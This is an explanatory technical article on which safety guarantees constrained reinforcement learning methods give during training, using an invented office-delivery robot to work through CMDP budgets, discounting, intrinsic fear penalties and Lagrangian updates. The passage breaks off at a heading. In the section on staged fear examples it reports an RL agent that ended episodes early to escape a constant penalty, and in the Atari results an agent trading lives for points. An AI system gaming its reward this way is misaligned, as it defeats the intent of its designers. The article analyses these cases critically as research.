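# What constrained reinforcement learning methods guarantee about safety during training

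## What a guarantee about safety during training has to say

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the step went. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Training usually runs in episodes of limited length, and everything returns to a starting position after each one. After one or more episodes, the learning algorithm makes an update, which changes the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The policy that the agent holds after a given update, and uses to gather the next data, is called a policy iterate. The agent learns that an action is bad by taking it, and nothing in this procedure distinguishes a mistake that wastes ten seconds from one that wrecks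 the machine.

The example throughout is an invented robot that learns to carry parcels through an office building. Its route passes an open stairwell. It trains for 1,000 episodes of up to 500 steps each, and a fall down the stairs ends the episode.

Researchers most often write the wish that it should not fall as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Each step now carries a cost beside the reward, and the cost records harm. The task is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

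J(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, E is the average over everything random in an episode, and d is the budget, the largest expected total cost allowed. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ = 1, all steps count equally and the total is a plain sum. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses this sum for episodes of fixed length. For the robot, a fall costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the budget is 0.03, which allows an average of at most three falls per hundred episodes.

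### A safe result and a safe way of getting there

Read literally, the CMDP constrains only the final policy. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) points out that training starts with a random policy and passes through a series of iterates, and that the harm done along the way is proportional to the sum of the expected costs of all these policies. An algorithm can therefore solve its CMDP perfectly even if the robot fell down the stairs in most of its first 300 episodes.

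A guarantee of "zero violation" may not cover training. Liu, Li and Yang prove that their algorithm returns, with high probability, a near-optimal policy with "zero violation". This guarantee applies to the returned policy, not to the learning episodes the algorithm needs first. The number of those episodes grows as the room under the budget shrinks.

How much safety violations during training matter depends on where the learning happens. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) distinguishes training in a simulator before deployment from learning in the real environment. A robot that falls in a simulator can be reset, but a fall in a building can damage the robot or injure someone. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and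 crawl, and a small drone to dodge obstacles, in simulation before putting the policies on hardware. Their theorem limits violations throughout training, but all the training-time violations in these experiments were simulated. Yang and colleagues add that good simulators are rare for tasks such as driving, and that a policy pre-trained in a simulator faces the same uncertainty as soon as it continues learning outside the known region.

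Most of the best-known methods do not guarantee safety during training. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) records whether each method's theory covers training, only the period after convergence, or neither. It credits one of the seventeen works it lists that constrain expected total cost while learning online with safety during training, and seven of the eight that require the cost to stay under a fixed threshold at every step. Much of this difference seems to come from what the every-step methods assume beforehand.

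### Five questions

A column of yes and no is a blunt instrument, however. The same survey enters no safety guarantee for the method of Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, who do prove a bound on the probability of failure at every update. A training-time guarantee, meaning a proved statement about the policies that the agent actually executes while it learns, needs a finer description. Learned fear penalties, Lagrangian methods, trust-region updates, safety critics, known safe policies and shields differ widely in their answers to these five questions:

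1. Which quantity does the guarantee bound? It may be the expected number of falls, the probability of any fall, or the cost at each single step. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, warn that a low expected total can conceal a large harm at one step when cheaper steps offset it.

2. For which policies does it hold? The candidates include the final policy, an average over all iterates, and each iterate that the robot runs.

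3. From what moment does it hold? The theorem of Mestres and colleagues keeps a policy that starts within the budget close to it throughout. If the first policy is over budget, the excess only decays from one update to the next. Suppose the untrained robot falls in 60% of episodes, updates its policy after every second episode, and sheds 1% of the remaining excess each time. Even with perfect estimates, the bound then permits about 110 falls on top of those that the budget allows.

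4. With what probability does it hold, and over what randomness? Chance enters twice. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ their algorithm keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. The δ covers the possibility that the data misled the algorithm. The budget covers the accidents of a policy that works exactly as intended, and those go on happening even if δ is zero.

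5. Under which assumptions does it hold? Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their agent never enters an unsafe state at any time step. That is about as strong as such statements get. It applies to an agent that knows in advance where each action leads, which states are safe to start from, and how fast danger can change from one place to the next.

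### What a budget of 0.03 allows

If the robot is exactly on budget throughout training, with a 0.03 chance of falling in each of 1,000 episodes, it always complies with the constraint but still falls 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 times on average. The chance that it never falls is 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 6 in 10¹⁴. If some iterates fall more often and others less, with the same average, that chance is even smaller.

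| Probability of a fall per episode | Expected falls in 1,000 episodes | Chance of no fall at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 30 | 6 in 10¹⁴ |
| 0.003 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.00005 | 0.05 | 95% |

A budget of 0.03 falls per episode allows thirty falls on average over 1,000 episodes. Whether that is tolerable depends on how dangerous the staircase is. For a 95% chance of no falls, the probability of a fall in each episode has to be about 0.00005, some 600 times below the budget.

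*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that tries to maximise the product, over all rounds of learning, of the chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round. To do this, the agent has to reduce the total chance of catastrophe across all rounds. Standard learning theory requires only that the average loss per round shrink towards zero, which allows any number of catastrophes as long as they become rarer.

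Because a fall ends the episode, the robot's expected number of falls equals its probability of falling. If it could get up and fall again, the two could differ, but a cap on the expected number would still cap the probability. By Boole's inequality, which Wachi and colleagues use to connect the two formulations, the probability of at least one fall is never greater than the expected number of falls. But if the cost measured damage instead of counting falls, an average of 0.03 would be compatible with one episode in a thousand that does damage of 30. Mani and colleagues treat avoiding such rare, very high-cost episodes as a separate aim of safe exploration, since a limit on the average does not prevent them.

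### What discounting hides

So far every step has counted equally. Many algorithms instead discount later steps, and Mestres and colleagues report that a discount factor below 1 gave them better results in practice. But discounting makes late falls count for very little against a safety budget. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 500, the last step of an episode, counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066 of a fall. A robot that falls down the stairs at the last step of every episode therefore has an expected discounted cost of about 0.0066, well inside a budget of 0.03. Any fall later than about step 350 counts for less than 0.03, so a policy that is certain to fall after that point satisfies the constraint, even though it would fall 1,000 times over the training run.

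Mestres and colleagues' appendix uses two inequalities to convert a discounted bound into a bound on the real probability of ever being in an unsafe state. That probability is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, which is at most γ⁻ᵀ times its discounted version, where T is the last step. For γ = 0.99 and T = 500, the factor γ⁻ᵀ is about 152, so guaranteeing a real fall probability of at most 0.03 would require a discounted budget of about 0.0002. The factor depends heavily on how the discount compares with the length of the episode. With γ = 0.999 and the same T, it is only about 1.6. A bound on discounted cost therefore means little without both the discount and the episode length.

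### Each update, or all of them

If the robot updates its policy after every second episode, it makes 500 updates over the run. A 99% guarantee could mean either that each individual update has a 99% probability of producing a policy within the budget, or that there is a 99% probability that all 500 updates do.

A guarantee that each update is safe with probability at least 99% is much weaker than a guarantee that all 500 updates are safe with that probability. The usual way to get from single updates to the whole run is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one update goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. Here the sum is 500 × 0.01 = 5, which is vacuous as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. If each update had a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 500 were safe would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7%. If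 the failures always happened together, the chance could be as high as 99%. The per-update guarantee is compatible with either case. It limits the average number of unsafe updates per run to at most five, but not how unsafe the resulting policies are.

Some theorems state how a guarantee for one update converts to a guarantee for the whole of training. Mestres and colleagues prove that their safety bound holds for all K updates together with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the failure probability allowed for one update. A 99% guarantee over 500 updates requires δ = 0.00002. The number of episodes needed per update grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.00002 roughly doubles it.

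The formula from Mestres and colleagues requires more than 12,000 episodes before each update to estimate the robot's fall rate to within 0.03, which is as large as the budget itself. The whole-run version requires more than 25,000, but the robot has only 1,000 episodes in all. They acknowledge that their experiments used fewer episodes than the theorem requires, and that the policies were safer in practice than the theory could certify.

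### Why zero falls need prior knowledge

No algorithm can guarantee that an agent will never fall if the agent can discover danger only by running into it, although that would be a simpler guarantee to ask for.

Suppose a robot could be in either of two buildings that look identical from its starting point. The door on the left opens onto a corridor in the first building and onto a stairwell in the second. Until the robot goes through the door, its experience is the same in both buildings, so it has to treat the door the same way in both. If it ever tries the door, it falls in the second building, but if it never does, it leaves the parcels beyond the corridor undelivered in the first. If there could also be a third building, with the stairwell behind the door on the right, standing still is the only harmless choice left, and the robot can rely on that only if somebody has told it that standing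 still is harmless. Plaut and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" under these conditions, since any untried action could turn out extremely well or extremely badly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues, whose agent receives only a signal that it has failed, likewise state that it must fail a few times during training.

Xiong and colleagues prove that, for an agent given no safe actions in advance, the total harm over training in the worst case grows at least in proportion to √(ST), where S is the number of states and T is the total number of steps. Training four times as long doubles this lower bound. The worst case must involve states only slightly over the safety threshold, which take many noisy visits to recognise. Where the dangerous states stand out clearly, as the foot of a staircase does, the total harm from their own algorithm practically stops growing as training gets longer, but the bound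 on it stays above zero.

Every stronger guarantee therefore requires some prior knowledge, often of a safe place to begin. Murali and colleagues observe that without one, the agent cannot certify any state as safe at the first step, so its first action may be unsafe. To go anywhere new, the agent must also be able to infer what is safe outside the region it already trusts, because it may collect data only inside that region. Yang and colleagues prove that the region can grow only if data from inside it rule out some possibilities outside it, and that this requires assuming continuity, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results. For example, if a robot knows a limit on how fast the floor can change, it can measure the floor a metre from the edge and infer something about the floor at ninety centimetres. Without such a limit, the measurement would not help it predict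 whether there was any floor one step further on.

Methods that rely on help from a person have the same requirement. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do, and assume that advice for one situation carries over to similar ones. They show that this assumption is not enough in general. In the worst case, an algorithm that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could certainly have avoided it. If the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, both the risk and the rate of questions can shrink to zero.

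An agent can sometimes train without any safety violations if it starts with the right knowledge and assumptions. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) gave their agent no model of the environment, only a starting policy that was safe but earned almost no reward. In simulated tasks with two to four state variables, the agent learned without a single violation, while earlier methods had hundreds before reaching decent rewards. The method relied on the safe starting policy and on the assumption that the errors of the model the agent learned during training stayed within that model's own error margins.

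## Learned fear penalties and why their theorems do not cover training

Subtracting a large number from a robot's reward every time it falls down the stairs may not teach it to keep off them. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, first released in 2016, showed that this kind of penalty can fail when the agent relies on a neural network, because the network forgets what it learned from earlier accidents. They proposed a method called intrinsic fear, which also penalises the agent for coming near an accident. They proved two theorems about the method, both of which limit how much reward the agent gives up but not how many accidents it has while it learns.

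### How an agent forgets an accident

The method builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that uses a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally takes a random one to explore. It stores its recent steps in a replay buffer and keeps training the network on samples from it.

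Suppose the robot falls twenty times and then learns to avoid the stairwell. The buffer then fills with uneventful trips, and the oldest steps drop out. Once the last fall is gone, no data corrects the network's estimates for the area around the stairs, and they shift as the network trains on other things. Eventually the estimates may favour the stairwell again, and the robot has to fall again to correct them. A larger penalty does not help, because penalised steps leave the buffer like all the others. Keeping every step forever only slows this process, since falls become an ever smaller share of the samples.

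Lipton and colleagues built a toy problem, Adventure Seeker, to isolate the effect. A player stands on a hill between positions 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right at each step, with random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the player's height, so the player earns more near the top, but going past either end causes a fall and ends the episode. The solution is to move right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above. The DQN quickly learned a good policy. With further training it collapsed into always moving right, which ends in a fall every time.

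### How the penalty works

Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model F, which scores each state from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to lead to catastrophe within a few steps. Someone must choose the number of steps, called the fear radius, in advance. The only other prior knowledge the method requires is the ability to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened.

If the fear radius is five and the robot falls, the agent puts the last five states before the fall into a danger buffer. The earlier states of that episode go into a safe buffer, along with all states from episodes without a fall. After every step, the agent trains the fear model on a sample drawn half from each buffer, with danger states labeled 1 and safe states labeled 0. Catastrophes are rare enough for the danger buffer to keep all of them, so the fear model can still train on them after the replay buffer has discarded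 them.

The fear score then enters the training of the Q-network. For a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, an ordinary DQN moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards r + max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. (The paper leaves the discount factor out of this formula.) Intrinsic fear moves the estimate towards

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

The weight λ is called the fear factor. If the step ends the episode, as a fall does, the target is just r − λ. Lipton and colleagues found that training was steadier when they phased in the penalty, so they raise λ from 0 to its full value over a set number of steps.

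The fear score is not a true probability, because half of every sample comes from the danger buffer, however rare falls are. If the robot falls once in 100 episodes, there are 5 danger states against almost 50,000 safe ones, and equal sampling makes each danger state count about 10,000 times as much as each safe one. A well-trained fear model would give a score of about 0.5 to a state from which one visit in 10,000 ends in a fall. This errs on the side of caution, but a limit on the fear score does not translate into a limit on falls.

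### What the two theorems bound

Theorem 1 compares the best policy for the original reward, π\*, with the best policy once the agent pays the penalty, π̃. Write R(π) for a policy's average reward per step (discounted if γ is below 1), and R_F(π) for the same average after subtracting the penalty. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that π\* is in a danger state with probability at most ε. Then

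R(π\*) ≥ R(π̃) ≥ R_F(π̃) ≥ R(π\*) − λε.

The left-hand inequality holds because π\* is the best policy for R, and the middle one because the penalty is never negative. The right-hand one holds because the agent could still choose π\* and incur at most λε in penalties, so π̃ must do at least that well. If the robot spends 2% of its steps near the stairs on its best delivery route and the fear factor is 0.5, the penalty lowers its average reward by at most 0.01 per step.

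This is a reassurance about performance. But the same reasoning yields a small result about safety, which follows from a line in Lipton and colleagues' proof. Suppose the fear model is exact, so that F is 1 in danger states and 0 elsewhere, and let D(π) be the share of steps that a policy spends in danger. Then R_F(π) = R(π) − λD(π). Since π̃ is the best policy under the penalty,

R(π̃) − λD(π̃) ≥ R(π\*) − λD(π\*).

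Rearranging gives λ[D(π\*) − D(π̃)] ≥ R(π\*) − R(π̃). The right-hand side cannot be negative, because π\* earns the most reward. So D(π̃) ≤ D(π\*), which means the penalised optimum is in danger no more often than the unpenalised one. By the same argument, a larger fear factor never leads to a more dangerous optimum.

However, time spent in danger is different from the number of accidents. In a 500-step episode, 2% is ten steps, which is enough for the robot to walk into the stairwell at the end of every episode, since with a fear radius of five only about five states on the way are within range. A robot that falls every time can therefore still satisfy the corollary, which by itself excludes only a robot that spends more time near the stairs than it would have without fear.

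Theorem 2 deals with a fear model that makes mistakes. The agent learns a classifier F̂ from N labelled states, and may also plan with a smaller discount factor γ′ ≤ γ. Let L be the return this costs, compared with training on the exact F and the true γ, averaged over the states that the resulting policy visits. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L = O( λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ′) · (V + log(1/δ))/N + (γ − γ′)/(1 − γ′) ).

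Here V is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, which measures how flexible the class is, and O hides a constant. If γ′ = γ, the second term vanishes and the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The return in this theorem includes the fear penalty, so a small loss also indirectly limits how much extra danger the classifier's errors can cause. Again, the theorem applies to the policy that is optimal for F̂, not to the policies that come before it in training.

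The hidden constant is large. The proof bounds the share of states that the fear model misclassifies by 3,200 × (V + log(1/δ))/N. The robot's training run contains at most 500,000 states, so with V = 100, modest for a neural network, and δ = 0.01, the bound comes to at least 67%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The bound also assumes that the labelled states come from the policy under study. In practice they come from earlier policies, so the paper's appendix adds a term for how much the visited states change from one update to the next. Lipton and colleagues expect this term to shrink as learning settles, but they do not bound it.

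### Accidents before the fear model works

Both theorems compare optimal policies, and the robot is not running one early in training, so they would remain true even if it fell in each of its first 900 episodes. The algorithm also gives little protection at this stage. The danger buffer is empty until the first fall, so the fear model has no examples of danger to learn from. The model's weights start out random, and the fear factor starts at zero.

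Even a perfect fear model would not stop the agent from taking a dangerous action, because it changes only the learning target. The new target affects behaviour once enough updates have moved the Q-network towards it, and the agent keeps exploring in the meantime. If the robot is one step from the stairwell and takes a random action 10% of the time, choosing among four directions, random exploration gives it a 2.5% chance of stepping into the stairwell, however high the fear score there.

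The fear model also does not help with new kinds of danger. After a robot falls down one staircase, the model may recognise a similar one as dangerous, but it will have no example of a lift shaft until the robot falls into one.

### What the experiments found

The experiments compare DQNs with and without intrinsic fear on two toy problems and three Atari games. In Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, which reached full strength after 1,000 steps. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs, while the ordinary DQN kept falling periodically. That is a large improvement, but an agent could still fall up to 14 times before it stopped.

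Theorem 1 may not explain much of this success. Average reward cannot exceed 1, so with a fear factor of 40 the bound is vacuous unless the best policy spends less than 2.5% of its time in danger. The reward in Adventure Seeker is highest just short of the edge, so the best policy may well stay near there.

Cart-Pole is a standard test problem in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The ordinary DQN settled into a constant rate of failures. With intrinsic fear and a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues therefore set the radius to 20. The right radius depends on how quickly the system can recover, and in this case they learned it from failures.

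In the Atari games, every lost life counted as a catastrophe, the fear radius was 5 and the fear factor was 0.5. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward and lost fewer lives than the ordinary DQN. In Freeway, the ordinary DQN earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way of playing in which extra points were worth losing lives for. A fixed penalty allows this trade whenever the reward is large enough.

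The method still has advantages. It needs no model of the environment and no safe policy to start from, and the main extra work is training a second network of about the same size as the first. Lipton and colleagues also found that it improved results, while the simpler remedy of training the DQN more often on its stored catastrophes did not. Suppose that forgetting makes an ordinary robot fall once every 50 episodes for as long as it trains, while a robot with intrinsic fear falls 14 times and then stops falling. The ordinary robot would fall 20 times over 1,000 episodes, only six more than the other, but 200 times over 10,000. The method therefore suits tasks in which a few accidents are acceptable but recurring accidents throughout training are not.

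### How large a fixed penalty has to be

Neither theorem gives guidance on how large the penalty should be. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give an answer for deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible result. The designer specifies which states are unsafe. Some other states are irrecoverable, meaning that an accident will follow no matter what the agent does, as when the robot is rolling towards the stairs too fast to brake. Thomas, Luo and Ma assume that the accident happens within H steps of reaching such a state.

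An agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and pays a penalty C at every step for ever. By taking an unsafe action, it can therefore collect the maximum reward r_max for at most H steps before it starts paying. If it stays safe, it collects at least the minimum reward r_min for ever. The safe choice has the higher discounted total whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, ten steps' notice (H = 10) requires a penalty of only 0.11 per step, equivalent to a one-time penalty of about 11. The penalty can be this small because the agent also loses all its future reward in an accident. The equivalent one-time penalty rises to about 173 for H = 100 and about 15,000 for H = 500, because discounting gives little weight to an accident that far off.

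If the penalty is large enough, the optimal policy never takes an unsafe action, but only when outcomes are deterministic. On a slippery floor, every route may carry some risk, and under a finite penalty the optimal policy will accept more risk for enough extra reward. A robot that loses 100 for a fall will accept a 1% risk of falling for any gain above 1.

The agent also cannot find the optimal policy until it knows how its environment works, so Thomas and colleagues prove a second result for an agent with a learned model. The model predicts a set of possible next states, which must always include the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in the set. If some action has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the agent's preferred action is safe. This comes closer to a training-time guarantee than anything in intrinsic fear, since it could hold for an agent that is still learning.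 However, their practical algorithm does not satisfy the result's conditions. It collects its first data with a random policy, and it averages over several models' predictions instead of taking the worst, because using the worst case made exploration too cautious. In four simulated tasks, the algorithm had far fewer accidents than several competing methods at similar reward.

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise proves that a sufficiently conservative penalty guarantees safety, then makes the method practical by adjusting the penalty using feedback from the environment. Both works need a model of the environment for their safety proofs, whereas intrinsic fear was appealing because it didn't need one.

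### Fear from staged examples

Several later systems borrow the idea of fear, often with reference to the amygdala, a brain region involved in responses to threat. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) keep fear as a penalty, but their agent does not need to have accidents first. They trained a memory network on 38 short sequences in which an agent approaches danger and 38 in which it does not. During training, the agent receives a penalty whenever its last few observations resemble the dangerous sequences closely enough to pass a threshold.

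Sanchez and colleagues tested this in Sidewalk, a simulated task in which stepping into the road ends the episode without any negative reward. Episodes lasted at most 150 steps. Over 1,000 training episodes, an ordinary agent averaged 115 steps, and agents with fear averaged 129, 135 or 108 depending on the threshold. The paper does not report deaths, but we can calculate a minimum from these averages. An average of 135 is about 15 steps short of the maximum, and ending an episode early removes at most 150 steps, so at least 10% of the episodes ended early. Since the agents almost never reached the goal, nearly all of those must have been deaths. Even the longest-lived agents therefore died about a hundred times or more during training.

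A fear penalty can backfire. An earlier version of the method, which recognised danger from single images, gave the agent a small constant penalty. Ending the episode was the quickest way to stop the penalty, and the average episode length fell to 61 steps, about half that of an agent with no fear model. This does not contradict the corollary, which requires a fear model that responds only to danger. Sanchez and colleagues offer experimental evidence for their method but advise against using it in critical infrastructure, because a badly set threshold may lead to risky behaviour.

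### Fear that acts on the choice of action

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of human and animal learning in which fear directly influences the agent's actions. One system learns the value of each action, Q(s, a), as usual. A separate Pavlovian system learns how much pain to expect from each state, V(s). The agent scores withdrawal actions by (1 − ω)Q(s, a) + ωV(s) and all others by (1 − ω)Q(s, a), and tends to choose the action with the highest score. The weight ω rises when outcomes are surprising and falls as they become predictable. Fear makes withdrawal more likely from the next step on, but does not rule out any action.

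Mahajan and colleagues measured the total pain an agent suffered over 1,000 learning episodes in a grid of painful and painless squares, which is the measure that matters for training. With the weight ω fixed at 0.5, the agent suffered less pain than without fear but needed more steps to reach its goal. With ω fixed at 0.9, it did badly on both measures because it wandered for so long that it ran into more pain. With the flexible weight, it was almost as safe as at 0.5 and considerably faster.

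These results depend on withdrawal actions that the agent learned beforehand in the same environment, and the pain totals cover only the 1,000 episodes that followed. The researchers also tuned the flexible weight separately for each environment, and they claim only that some setting eases the trade-off between safety and speed. The expected pain and the weight both start at zero everywhere, so the agent has to be hurt before fear can guide it.

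They also tested 28 people in a virtual-reality game with electric shocks. A model with a flexible fear weight fitted their choices better than one with a fixed weight, although direct measures of behaviour showed no significant effect. This is evidence about how people learn, not a safety guarantee. In a later review, *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2026) describe the fear system as enforcing a soft constraint. They argue that a separate memory for punishment is useful because later rewards, however large, cannot overwrite it. The danger buffer in intrinsic fear exists for a similar reason. They also note that such rules of thumb need little computation but can bias what the agent learns.

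### Fear as a constraint

Systems for autonomous driving more often use fear as the cost in a constraint. The best known is FNI-RL, from *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* by He, Wu and colleagues (2023). According to the researchers' university, NTU in Singapore (2024), it builds fear from expected harm and uncertainty. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, explain that the policy maximises reward while keeping its accumulated fear under a bound, and an imagined adversary tries to maximise that fear. The system's code repository, *FNI-RL* (TMIS-Turbo), describes training in the traffic simulator SUMO, where a collision harms nobody. He and colleagues report fewer safety violations than other learning agents and performance comparable to that of 30 certified human drivers. They present these as experimental results, not as a bound on collisions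 during training.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) independently tested FNI-RL during training, as a baseline for its own system, SAGE. Simulated cars trained on one route for 1,000 episodes and then on an unfamiliar route for another 500. After the switch, FNI-RL's success rate dropped clearly and its collisions and red-light violations increased, as they did for an agent without fear. Fear did help the finished policy. In separate tests after training, on 100 deliberately dangerous scenarios, FNI-RL collided in 29% of cases and the agent without fear in 44%.

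SAGE was less affected by the switch, colliding in 13% of the same tests. It limits average fear through an adjustable weight and hands control to an expert when fear passes a threshold. In the route experiment, the expert was a policy already trained on whichever route was being used, including the new one. The protection therefore came largely from knowledge the learner did not have, and the comparison leaves out the accidents the expert had during its own training.

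Hu and colleagues also give collisions a fixed penalty, which they set using a formula like that of Thomas and colleagues plus a term for fear. Their derivation subtracts the fear penalty once per trajectory, but their value function subtracts it at every step, so ranking safe trajectories above unsafe ones may require a larger collision penalty than the formula gives. Even a large enough penalty only ensures that the true values rank trajectories this way, and the agent still has to learn those values.

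The earlier "Feariosity" model combines fear with curiosity. In *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*, Hu, Mo and colleagues (2025) use it to constrain a ground vehicle's policy and to choose which stored experiences to learn from, based on how threatening and unfamiliar they are. They report better data efficiency and final performance in training, and higher success rates in deployment. These claims are empirical and do not cover the number of accidents during training.

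Brain-SAD, the system of Rong and colleagues, uses fear both as a constraint and as an override. It predicts the surrounding traffic over the next few steps and derives a fear signal from the prediction. When fear is mild, a long-term policy treats it as a cost to keep under a limit. When fear is strong, a short-term policy replaces the risky action with one from a region estimated to be safe, and widens or narrows that region according to the neighbouring vehicles. The main results are higher success rates and shorter times to finish the task and to recover from a collision. These results are again experimental and give little information about how many collisions occurred during training.

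Replacing an action protects the car immediately, but the protection is only as good as the system's predictions of what other vehicles can do. If a neighbouring car brakes harder than the system predicted it could, the replacement action may itself cause a crash.

The long-term policy, FNI-RL and SAGE each solve a constrained problem, but the guarantees of constrained reinforcement learning apply to them only if they meet its assumptions, which a learned fear signal makes difficult. The guarantees assume a cost that records harm and whose definition stays fixed throughout training. Fear is a network's prediction of harm, and it changes each time the network learns. If the network fails to predict a danger, its fear output is low, so the agent can satisfy the constraint while it keeps having accidents.

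SAGE defines fear at each step as F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂, where ĉ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ̂ is the model's uncertainty and β is a weight between 0 and 1. The constraint keeps average fear below a limit F₀. If ĉ never underestimates the true probability, which is a strong assumption about a network in training, then the average probability of a violation per step is at most F₀/β, because uncertainty cannot be negative. With β = 0.5 and F₀ = 0.01, this bound is 2% per step, or ten expected violations in an episode of 500 steps, so it does not limit the probability of an accident during the episode. To guarantee the parcel robot's budget of 0.03 falls per episode, F₀ would have to be 0.00003. Average uncertainty would then have to stay below 0.00006, which is unlikely while the agent is still learning its way around a building.

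## Lagrangian methods: a budget met on average, at convergence

A fixed penalty that works for one robot may fail for another. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to move while keeping their average motor torque below 25% of the maximum. With a fixed penalty weight of 0.1 on torque, a two-legged walker averaged 13.6%, but a humanoid averaged 28.5%. With a weight of 100, the humanoid still averaged 30.5%. Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training, raising it while the agent is over budget and lowering it while the agent is under.

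Write V(π) for a policy's expected total reward in an episode. The Lagrangian combines it with the expected cost J(π) and the budget d:

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(J(π) − d).

The weight λ, which is never negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. Kushwaha and colleagues describe it as the price of violating the constraint. For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step earns r − λc, its reward minus λ times its cost. The algorithm alternates between two updates:

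- policy: θ ← θ + α∇[V(π) − λJ(π)]
- multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J(π) − d))

θ denotes the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and ∇ denotes the direction in which the bracketed expression increases fastest. The step sizes α and η set how far each update moves. The method requires no model of the environment and no safe starting policy, and it works with almost any learning algorithm, which helps explain its popularity.

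### Six updates by hand

Suppose the delivery robot can take a short route past the stairwell or a safe detour. The short route earns 0.5 more reward per trip on average, but the robot falls on one in ten of those trips. A budget of 0.03 falls per trip therefore lets it take the short route on at most 30% of its trips. A multiplier of 5 cancels the short route's advantage, since 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

With step sizes α = 1 and η = 100, the updates are

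λ ← λ + 100(0.1x − 0.03), then x ← x + 0.5 − 0.1λ.

The robot runs 50 episodes before each pair of updates. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it knows its fall rate exactly. Some way into training, x is 40% and λ is 3.

1. The fall rate is 0.04, so the robot is over budget and λ rises to 4. That is still below 5, so the short route is still worth more than the detour, and x rises to 50%.
2. The fall rate is now 0.05. The multiplier rises to 6, and x drops to 40%.
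3. The fall rate is 0.04, still over budget, so λ rises again, to 7. This cuts x to 20%.
4. The fall rate is 0.02, within the budget. The multiplier drops only to 6, which still favours the detour, so x falls further, to 10%.

Two more updates bring the robot back to where it began:

| Block of 50 episodes | Short-route share | Fall rate | Multiplier after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.04 | 4 |
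| 2 | 50% | 0.05 | 6 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.04 | 7 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.02 | 6 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.01 | 4 |
| 6 | 20% | 0.02 | 3 |

The multiplier lags behind the violations because it is a running total of past excesses. It was too low to stop the robot from becoming more dangerous after the first block, and it kept rising after the fall rate had peaked. Real data would make this worse because, with 50 episodes per block, a single extra fall raises the measured rate by 0.02 and the multiplier by 2.

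### What strong duality proves

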